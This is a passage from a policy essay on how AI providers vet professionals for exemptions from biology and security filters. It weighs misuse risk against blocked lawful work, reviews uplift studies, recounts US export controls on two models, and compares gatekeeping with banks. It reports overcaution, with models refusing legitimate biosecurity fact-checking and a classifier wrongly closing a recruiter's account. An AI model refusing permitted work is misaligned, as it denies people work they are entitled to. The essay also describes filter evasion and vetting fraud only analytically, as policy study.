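| Stolen or lent account | A thief copies a key, or a scientist lets a friend log in | Hardware keys, short-lived credentials and alerts about unusual devices or volumes | A friend who borrows the hardware key and works at the same desk |
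| Honest project that drifts | Work on one vaccine leads to questions about a different pathogen | Regular comparison with the declaration, and renewal after a fixed period | Slow change within a vague declaration |

Forged certificates belong in the first row, and better login security does not stop them. Hardware keys don't stop insiders either, because insiders have valid keys. A hardware key stops most thieves, but it doesn't stop a user from sharing access by handing the key over. The only sign of sharing the provider sees may be that one virologist appears to have a dozen unrelated research projects.

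Different causes often produce the same warning sign. Suppose an account approved for work on influenza vaccines starts sending questions about a plant toxin. The provider should check the login first. If the requests come from an unknown device in another country, the provider can end the session and phone the user.

If the login looks normal, the provider can ask the company's named contact whether the scientist has a new project. If the contact doesn't know of one, the scientist may be misusing the company's access. If the contact confirms the project, the provider should still ask for evidence, since a front company would confirm it too. When the provider suspects the company itself, it should review the original application before calling anyone.

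Most such questions will probably have an ordinary answer, such as a new grant or a colleague on leave. The company then needs to amend its declaration, and the provider must decide whether to extend the exemption to the new task. The filter can keep blocking the toxin questions while the provider decides, but the scientist should be able to continue the influenza work.

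## Weighing misuse against blocked work

An exemption helps people whose lawful work the filter was blocking, but it also helps any attacker who gets through the vetting. A provider can consider the exemption worthwhile if the total benefit to the lawful users it admits is greater than the harm the admitted attackers are likely to cause.

### A break-even rule

The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the number of lawful users admitted by the yearly value of access to each.
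2. Estimate how many malicious users the vetting would admit.
3. Divide the first figure by the second, which gives the break-even harm per attacker.
4. Compare that with the extra harm to expect from one admitted attacker, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its added probability.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and five are malicious. Vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the rest, so it admits about 9,000 lawful users and, on average, half a malicious one. If access is worth $5,000 a year to each lawful user, they gain about $45 million a year. Dividing that by 0.5, the exemption breaks even if each malicious user admitted causes about $90 million in harm.

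Few criminals do $90 million of damage. But an extra 9 in 100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, such as a severe pandemic, would add $90 million in expected damage and cancel the whole benefit.

The provider could also tighten the vetting so that it stops 99% of malicious applicants but rejects 40% of lawful ones. The benefit would fall by about $15 million, to $30 million, and the vetting would keep out another 0.45 attackers on average. Stricter vetting is therefore better if the expected harm per attacker exceeds about $33 million. With it, the exemption is worth having until that harm reaches about $600 million.

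| Expected extra harm per admitted attacker | Equivalent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below $33 million | Below 3.3 in 100,000 | Exemption with ordinary vetting |
| $33 million to $600 million | 3.3 to 60 in 100,000 | Exemption with strict vetting |
| Above $600 million | Above 60 in 100,000 | No exemption |

A provider that calculated only the $90 million figure could choose ordinary vetting when strict vetting would be worth much more. If each attacker causes $80 million of harm, ordinary vetting has a net benefit of $5 million, while strict vetting has a net benefit of $26 million.

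The example leaves out the cost of the vetting, which at $200 per application would be $2 million. It also assumes that the provider knows how well its vetting works, although tests using shell companies in other industries found that checks often fail.

### What counts as extra

The rule counts only the harm that an attacker couldn't have done without the exemption. An attacker who is denied an exemption can still use the fallback model, open-weight models and the scientific literature. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise defines a model's contribution as the risk with the model minus the risk without it. If an attacker has a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with the fallback model and 5 in 100,000 with the exempt model, the exemption adds 3 in 100,000.

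The $5,000 for lawful users should likewise count only the value the exempt model adds over the fallback. When the fallback is nearly as good, an exemption therefore adds little benefit and little harm.

The fallback model is already capable in biology. Anthropic treats Mythos 5, like many of its earlier models, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It added Fable 5's wider biology filter to address a different danger, that the model could help expert teams develop new weapons. The most important measurement for a biology exemption is therefore how much more the exempt model helps experts than the fallback does.

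The baseline also depends on the attacker. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's unfiltered biology abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model's weights. Such a state would gain less from a fraudulent exemption than a small group that couldn't steal the model, although fraud might be cheaper and harder to detect.

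The safety case estimates yearly harm from test results by assuming that an assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who would have succeeded eventually, but it fails for one who, without the assistant, would have made a fatal mistake or never tried.

### How much models help novices

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI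 completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests those models are unlikely to have a very large effect in the laboratory, but it can't show whether they have a useful effect or none.

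Models helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. If attackers can get the same information from a public model, an exemption adds less to what they can do.

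One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another explanation by rereading the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose and join pieces of DNA. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work.

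The notebooks showed that many participants requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%, not 21%. But those 29 may have been more careful than the other participants, so 41% may be too high for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect.

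Some biologists doubt that inexperience ever did much to prevent misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Automation may also reduce the need for manual skill. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe an experiment in which scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly.

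Greater skill doesn't translate directly into more attacks, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and somewhere to work. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their judgement about this hypothetical result is one of the few attempts to estimate risk from laboratory performance.

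### How much models help experts

Most people who pass vetting for a biology exemption are trained scientists, so evidence about novices is only partly relevant. An attacker who passes will probably be a scientist or have one as an accomplice.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each team to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists, and the other three specialized in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams scored higher than all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

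Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic also had experts in biological defence rate how much the model helped them plan a catastrophic attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the score for advice that few people in the world could offer.

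These models still make serious errors. In a trial with Mythos 5, five teams planned catastrophic biological attacks, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Mythos 5.1 sometimes presented guesses about yields and doses as facts. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors than other users did, so an exempt model may be most dangerous when used by a scientist who could already do much of the work.

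These exercises were small, the company ran them on its own models, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. They show that the strongest models help experts. But they compared specialists with generalists or relied on experts' impressions, and did not compare Mythos with Opus, the fallback, so they don't show how much of that help an attacker would lose by having to use Opus.

Chan and colleagues recommend measuring the effect separately for each kind of attacker. Lone attackers gain information but often can't carry out the physical work. Organised groups can combine the information with their members' skills and equipment. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but even a small improvement could matter more in a large programme. Insiders are a particular problem for exemptions because they can pass the identity and authorisation checks that keep others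 out.

### Gun shops, penetration testers and virologists

The break-even rule gives different results in different trades. The figures below are illustrative and assume that ordinary and strict vetting work as well as they do in the first example. The last three rows give the expected extra harm per attacker at which the provider should move to a more cautious policy.

| | Firearms retail | Penetration testing | Pathogen research |
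|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious applicants | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| Value of access per lawful user | $500 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Start vetting above | $28,000 | $440,000 | $11 million |
| Use strict vetting above | $830,000 | $13 million | $330 million |
| Grant no exemptions above | $15 million | $240 million | $6 billion |

A gun shop might want help with product descriptions, stock lists and shipping rules. A criminal could learn almost nothing from these that isn't on the shop's website, so the extra harm is close to zero, well below $28,000. The provider should allow these requests from everyone, because vetting would only make honest shopkeepers fill in forms. Selling guns doesn't require instructions for making them untraceable, so the shop has no claim to an exemption for those.

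Penetration testers need help that a criminal could use against a real victim, and Mythos is much better than Opus at writing working exploits. If each admitted criminal would carry out one extra ransomware attack a year, causing $5 million in damage, the provider should use ordinary vetting. Strict vetting would shut out about 3,000 more lawful testers, whose work is worth more than the damage prevented. But for help with attacks on power grids, the expected harm might be $100 million per attacker, which would justify strict vetting. This supports Anthropic's decision to divide its security programme into tiers.

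In pathogen research, the right exemption policy depends on a very small probability. If an exemption gives an attacker an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar pandemic, the expected harm is $100 million and ordinary vetting is enough. At 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and vetting should be strict. At 1 in 100, it is $10 billion and the provider should grant no exemptions. A provider can't determine from the evidence on novices and experts which of these probabilities is closest to the truth.

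The high thresholds for pathogen research come from the assumption that only one applicant is malicious. If there were five, the thresholds would fall to about a fifth of their current level. The provider can rely less on these guesses by applying the rule to each task separately. An exemption for choosing a vaccine's target may do more good than harm under ordinary vetting, even if one for growing the pathogen needs strict vetting.

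### The argument for precaution

A provider can correct an unnecessary block next month but can't undo a pandemic, so it makes sense to accept many unnecessary blocks until there is better evidence. Anthropic used this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

Uncertainty about the probability strengthens the argument. Suppose a provider is 90% sure that admitting an attacker adds only a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the added risk is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the figure the provider considers most likely. For a trillion-dollar catastrophe, that means $1 billion of expected harm per attacker admitted. With that much expected harm, even strict vetting would not make the exemption in the first example worthwhile.

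There are also reasons to think capable attackers exist. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-related weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 above 10%, even with practical safeguards. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But it covered AI as a whole, and exempt users may account for very little of that risk.

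Misuse would mostly harm people who don't benefit from the exemption. A drug company gains from its exemption and the provider gains a customer, while a pandemic would kill people who had no say in the decision. A provider can reasonably require the benefits to exceed the risks by a larger margin when the risks fall on others than when only its customers bear them.

An AI company can be justified in taking precautions without proof that the danger is real. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk, and found no published information from four of them. They concluded that the existing tests did not strongly show that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, partly because the tests did not account for hands-on skill and access to laboratories. They still thought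 Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out the danger.

Taken too far, though, this reasoning would justify blocking anything with a conceivable link to a catastrophe, including a virology textbook. The requirement to count only extra harm limits this, because a provider that wants to block a task should be able to explain what its model would give an attacker that the fallback couldn't.

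### The argument for access

Blocking can also do permanent harm. Suppose a new drug will save 10,000 lives a year, and a filter delays it by a month. About 830 people would die as a result, and changing the filter later wouldn't bring them back. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the delay costs $8.3 billion. If the 9,000 lawful users in the first example together had a 1% chance of speeding up such a drug by a month, that would add $83 million to the benefit, almost twice the $45 million they gain themselves.

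The $5,000 figure therefore leaves out most of the value of successful research, which goes to patients. Most of the value of security work also goes to others, since one fix can protect everyone who uses a program. If a filter blocks the tester who would have found a flaw, the flaw remains, and attackers may find it with a model that has no filter.

Filters can obstruct work on the danger they are meant to prevent. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because the review discussed dual-use technology and ways to evade safeguards, and Turner eventually gave up and checked it by hand. Turner lost only time, but a laboratory developing a treatment during an outbreak might have less time to spare.

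Wybitul points out that more specialised knowledge makes a model both more valuable to professionals and more dangerous, so the best balance between preventing misuse and allowing lawful work will change as models improve and will differ between fields. A filter that barely hindered a biologist in 2025 could keep the same biologist from using a much better tool in 2027.

Supporters of access have to show that blocking does more than inconvenience lawful users. Many blocked scientists will finish their work with the fallback, a little later or at greater expense, and most projects never produce a drug. The case for access is strongest where the fallback is clearly worse and the result would benefit many people. Precaution is easiest to justify for tasks where one wrongly approved user could cause a catastrophe.

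### The missing measurements

Nobody has published good estimates of the main inputs to the rule:

| Input | What is known | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are malicious | Almost nothing | Investigate a random sample of applicants in depth, which would still miss good liars |
| Share of malicious applicants the vetting stops | Only results from other industries | Send in fictitious applicants |
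| Value of access over the fallback | A few tests on particular tasks | Admit some qualified applicants early, chosen at random, and compare their work with that of the others |
| Extra ability an attacker gains | Trials that compare AI with the internet | Compare the exempt model with the fallback |
| Chance that an attacker uses that ability to cause a catastrophe | Disputed expert judgement | No direct method |

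Wybitul suggests using partial rollouts to measure how access controls affect users. Comparing users admitted early with those admitted later would be a version of this. Providers already have a reason to admit people in stages, since they can't process every application at once.

A trial to measure how much the exempt model adds to attackers' ability would be affordable. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The $1.9 million is about 4% of one year's benefit in the first example. A new trial could give one group the exempt model and the other the fallback, and include trained biologists as well as novices. It would need more participants or easier tasks than the earlier trial, so that enough people succeeded to show a difference. The team would also have to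 work faster, to finish before providers replaced the model.

The last input will probably remain a guess. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that reliable estimates are lacking for rare, severe events such as attacks with biological weapons. A provider can still publish the range it considers plausible and the thresholds for each task. If the whole range falls below the threshold for strict vetting, ordinary vetting is enough despite the uncertainty. If the range crosses a threshold, outsiders can see which assumption the decision depends on and challenge it.

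## Who decides, and what a refused applicant can do

A virologist who is refused an exemption can lose access to the strongest models, so it matters who made the decision and who can correct it. AI companies now mostly decide alone. A government office could decide instead, as governments do for exports, or an independent body could certify users for several companies. Whoever decides needs to understand the applicant's work, respond quickly, treat similar cases alike, handle applicants from many countries and be accountable for mistakes.

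### The Commerce Department's record

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 37,943 export licence applications in the 2023 fiscal year, took 38 days on average to process them and refused 2%, according to JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments*. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* puts the average at 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications. The main text of that report doesn't give a refusal rate.

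The 2% refusal rate understates how often applicants fail to get a licence. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS approved 85% of applications in 2023. It therefore neither approved nor refused about 13%, or some 4,900. BIS can return an application without a decision if the exporter doesn't supply enough information in time. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that leaving out these returns can skew the approval rate. If the 13% is counted, about one application in seven did not lead to a licence.

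Results also vary by destination. Shepardson reports that in fiscal 2022 officials refused or returned about 30% of applications involving China and took 77 days to process them, compared with 40 days for all applications. The European Commission reports 487 denials and 18,549 individual licences in the European Union in 2024, or about one denial for every 38 licences.

An average processing time can hide the longest waits because it includes only applications BIS has finished processing. If BIS decides eight applications in 30 days each and leaves two undecided for a year, its average is still 30 days. CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, and 56% put their average wait above 180 days. The US-China Business Council surveyed another 31 companies in July. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding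 competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 66% had licences pending for at least three months and 31% for one to two years. About a third complained of delays in the licences they need for foreign employees in the United States to work with controlled technology.

These companies want faster licensing, and those with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. Most companies in the CSIS group make chips or chipmaking equipment, which officials examine closely. The surveys therefore show that long waits happen, but not how common they are across all exports.

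BIS points out that its average is below the 90 days the law allows, despite a 43-day government shutdown. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren blames delays on the loss of about 20% of the Commerce Department's staff. She also cites reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has stalled applications in order to review large numbers of documents. Several firms in the CSIS survey had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out the status of an application, which a small laboratory couldn't easily do.

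A government office has access to information that companies lack. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security consults other departments, which may hold secret intelligence about a buyer. This helps only if the departments share what they know, and the Government Accountability Office has recommended that Commerce give the reviewing agencies all relevant information.

Before it refuses an export licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security must tell the exporter the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, its specific reasons. It must also say what changes, if any, would make it reconsider, and name an official who can discuss the case. The exporter has 20 days to respond and, after a final refusal, 45 days to appeal.

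According to BIS, the appeal goes to the Under Secretary, who heads the bureau that made the decision. If the reports about Kessler are right, some exporters would be appealing to the person who held up their application. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies.

### Export controls on two AI models

In June 2026, BIS used its export powers to decide who could use two of Anthropic's models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, BIS issued the order restricting foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. According to DW, the BIS order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

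Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. In a 30 June letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

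Nationality is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, a Canadian vaccine scientist in Boston would have lost access, while an American convicted of hacking could have kept it.

The legal basis was also doubtful. BIS treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that a model's future answers don't fit this rule, because nobody can release something that doesn't exist yet. BIS could have put the models on its control list instead, but in 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*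 says the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, says the government's action may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models. It objects to letting a president use such a power in secret, without standards or court review.

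The government soon made a similar request of OpenAI, which on 26 June limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. The government approved a wider release on 8 July. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, reports that OpenAI opposed making government-run access "the long-term default".

The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches the same conclusion. No law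 requires AI companies to get a licence, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to agree. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to get information about the framework.

An informal system like this can be worse for a refused company than a formal one, because a company that agrees to a request has no refusal to appeal and can't show that officials broke rules it has never seen. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones that a blocked user could download.

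The terms for Mythos 5.2, which is open to vetted applicants in security and the life sciences, no longer mention a limit to US organisations. But the US government still helps review every application for the highest security tier. If a German firm applied for that tier to test a German power grid, American officials would help review its application.

### When the provider decides alone

An AI company knows what its model can do and can see how people use it. It can also decide faster than BIS, at least in simpler cases. Its weakness is accountability. Anthropic judges whether a violation has occurred and has sole discretion to withdraw a security exemption after one. Rejected applicants can reapply, but the programme's guide doesn't mention an appeal or commit Anthropic to giving reasons.

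Reapplying helps an applicant who forgot a document. It helps much less when the reviewer misunderstood a tester's work, because the tester may not know what went wrong and the same company will judge the second application.

Anthropic offers a review in related cases. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) told approved users that they could report a suspected false positive and that its staff would look at the specific block. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* directs people to an appeal form if they think the company wrongly closed their account. Anthropic could extend the same process to applicants it refuses an exemption.

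An appeal is of little use if nobody reads it properly. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes pasting job candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to fill offensive security posts. OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what looked like a standard message. The recruiter concluded that no human had read it. This is a single case, told only by the recruiter, but a reply that addressed the CVs would have shown that someone had read the appeal.

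### A gatekeeper with its own drug programme

Anthropic does its own research in drug development and molecular biology, and it also decides which outside biologists can use its strongest model with fewer filters. If a small biotechnology company applies for an exemption to work on a drug that Anthropic is also pursuing, Anthropic would gain by refusing or delaying the application. The application could also reveal the company's unpublished plans to Anthropic.

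Anthropic has given a partial answer. According to R&D World, it says its drug programme is for neglected diseases that ordinary drug companies wouldn't pursue, and that it wants the experience and credibility to sell them its tools. If it keeps to such diseases, it will have few commercial rivals. But university groups and charities also work on them, and Eric Kauderer-Abrams, one of Anthropic's life sciences leaders, did not say what the company would do with a promising drug. In SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*, an Anthropic speaker says the company must put as much work into safeguards as into its models' abilities, but this doesn't address fairness to competitors.

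The conflict may be greater in security, where Anthropic already sells its own code scanner, Claude Security. A firm that wants to build a rival scanner on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval, and can't yet get that approval if its customers would write their own prompts.

Commercial pressure can also make Anthropic too generous. A large drug company may spend millions on Claude, so the sales team would want a quick approval even if the application had gaps. No known decision shows either kind of bias. Still, Anthropic could reduce the risk by keeping applications away from its drug researchers and sales staff, and by letting an outsider decide any case involving a competitor.

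### What happened when banks became gatekeepers

Banks have had this kind of power for much longer. Governments fine them for handling criminal money and require them to know their customers. Some banks respond by closing or refusing accounts for a whole category of customers instead of assessing each one, a practice called de-risking.

A bank can have a financial reason to refuse a lawful customer. Suppose it earns $1,000 a year from a small money-transfer business but has to spend $3,000 checking its transactions. The bank loses money even if the business is honest, and a fine would make the loss much larger.

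The GAO surveyed banks near the US border with Mexico for a 2018 report and estimated that about 80% had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. A similar share had limited or refused accounts for some kinds of high-risk customer. Some of the closures were surely right, since a bank should drop a customer it reasonably suspects of laundering money. Refusing whole groups of customers is stronger evidence of de-risking.

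Banks also avoid some trades for other reasons. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks all had policies between 2020 and 2023 that restricted certain lawful businesses or gave them extra scrutiny. These included firearms, oil and gas, tobacco and adult entertainment.

President Trump addressed the problem in an executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It says banks should base decisions on individual, objective analysis of risk. Trump told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from guidance where it could lead to politicised or unlawful refusals, and to look for banks whose policies lead to such refusals. The order mainly concerns customers whom banks reject because of their politics, their religion, or a lawful business that the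 bank disfavours for political reasons. It does less for the money-transfer business above, which the bank drops because of cost.

Banks have good reasons to want discretion. They can face heavy penalties if they keep the wrong customer, and they often have to act on suspicion before anyone can prove a crime. US law also forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them for suspicious activity, so the bank can't always explain its decision honestly. If regulators forced banks to keep every customer they couldn't prove guilty, criminals would benefit too.

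An AI provider has similar incentives. It earns little from one virologist but could face public outrage and lawsuits if it approved the wrong one. If only two or three companies offer the strongest models and all of them reason this way, the whole field could lose access even though no law bans its work. The comparison with banks is imperfect because a refused scientist can still use the fallback model, while a business without a bank account may have to close. Providers have also built programmes to admit high-risk professions, which is the opposite of de-risking. The danger will be greatest after a scandal, when a provider may find it easier to close a programme than to improve its checks.

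### A certifier that several providers trust

An independent body could employ virologists and security experts to check applicants for every provider. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST, which assesses security testing firms, and full membership of FIRST, the association of incident response teams. But these organisations did not design their checks to decide who should have a less filtered AI model.

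| | Provider alone | Government office | Independent certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Knows the model and sees its use, but may know little about an applicant's field | Has intelligence and police records, but may lack technical staff | Can hire specialists, but sees misuse only if providers report it |
| **Speed** | Days to weeks | About two months on average for exports, and sometimes far longer | Unknown, though one check could serve several providers |
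| **Consistency** | One standard within a company, different ones between companies | Published rules, which can change with the government | One standard for all participating providers |
| **Accountability** | Few duties to explain a refusal | Notice of reasons, an internal appeal and oversight by Congress | Depends on who funds and audits it |
| **Reach across borders** | Wherever the company offers its service | Strong at home, but foreigners have little influence over it | Could have branches in many countries, but governments can overrule it |

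The main drawback of a single certifier is that its mistakes apply everywhere. Suppose three providers each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent. An honest applicant who tries all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being refused by all of them. With a single certifier that has the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 10. But separate decisions help attackers too. If each provider wrongly approves 10% of attackers, one who tries all three has about a 27% chance of being approved by at least one, compared with 10% under the single certifier.

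A certifier therefore has to be more accurate than the providers it replaces and have a better appeals process. It should also not depend on fees from the people it approves, since formation agents who depended on such fees often skipped their checks.

The three deciders could divide the work. If a vaccine company applied, the certifier would confirm that the laboratory and its scientists are genuine. The provider would decide which tasks to unlock, and would monitor their use. The government would warn the certifier and the provider about known weapons programmes, and would make the final decision only for the few tasks that could threaten national security.

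### What a refused applicant should get

Published criteria would let applicants judge their chances before they apply. Anthropic's list of evidence for penetration testers is a good example, and both companies could write a similar list for biologists. They can keep some warning signs secret, such as patterns that reveal a front company, and still publish the basic requirements.

A refusal should state which requirement the applicant didn't meet and what evidence could change the decision, as an American export notice does. These details would sometimes help a criminal, so the provider should be able to withhold them when it suspects fraud. Similarly, for contracts made since late April 2026, British banks and other payment firms generally have to give 90 days' notice and an explanation before they close an account, with exceptions for suspected serious crime.

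Deadlines need a consequence, since exporters face delays even though the law sets a limit. A bill before the U.S. Congress describes the harm these delays do to American business. According to congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, BIS would have to decide within 90 days, explain any delay that reached 120 days and report its processing times every quarter. An AI provider could promise to send late applications to a senior reviewer, who must tell the applicant the reason for the delay. The clock should stop while the provider waits for the applicant to answer a question, as BIS's clock does. Otherwise a provider might refuse incomplete applications just to meet its deadline.

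The person who hears an appeal should not work for the team that made the decision, and should come from outside the provider if the provider competes with the applicant. If a provider refused 3,000 people a year, one in ten of them appealed and each appeal took four hours, the appeals would take up less than one full-time reviewer's hours. A harder question is whether the reviewer could force a provider to grant an exemption the provider considers dangerous. A safer rule would let the reviewer order a new decision with written reasons, and publish how often the provider still refuses.

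If the government makes the decision, a refused applicant may also have constitutional rights. Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any system for licensing model weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it wouldn't help an applicant whom a private company refused on its own initiative.

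Providers should also publish how many people apply, how many they approve and how long decisions take, including for the slowest tenth. They should count withdrawn and incomplete applications separately, to avoid the confusion in the export figures. Breaking the rates down by country, field and size of organisation would show whether small laboratories or foreign scientists do worse. None of this requires naming applicants. A 2025 law makes the Commerce Department give Congress the names behind some licence applications. Those reports are kept from the public, but a lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) warned that a leak could damage a company's reputation.

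A provider that vets applicants carefully needs some legal protection, or it will have the same reason as a bank to refuse anyone risky. US law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over reports of suspicious activity. A similar law could protect an AI provider from liability when an approved user deceives it, if the provider followed published checks and monitored the account. The protection should end if the provider ignored a clear warning sign. Even with that limit, victims of an attack might have nobody to sue except a criminal with no money. Lawmakers could require protected providers to pay into a compensation fund, so that the companies that profit from exemptions bear some of the cost when one goes wrong.
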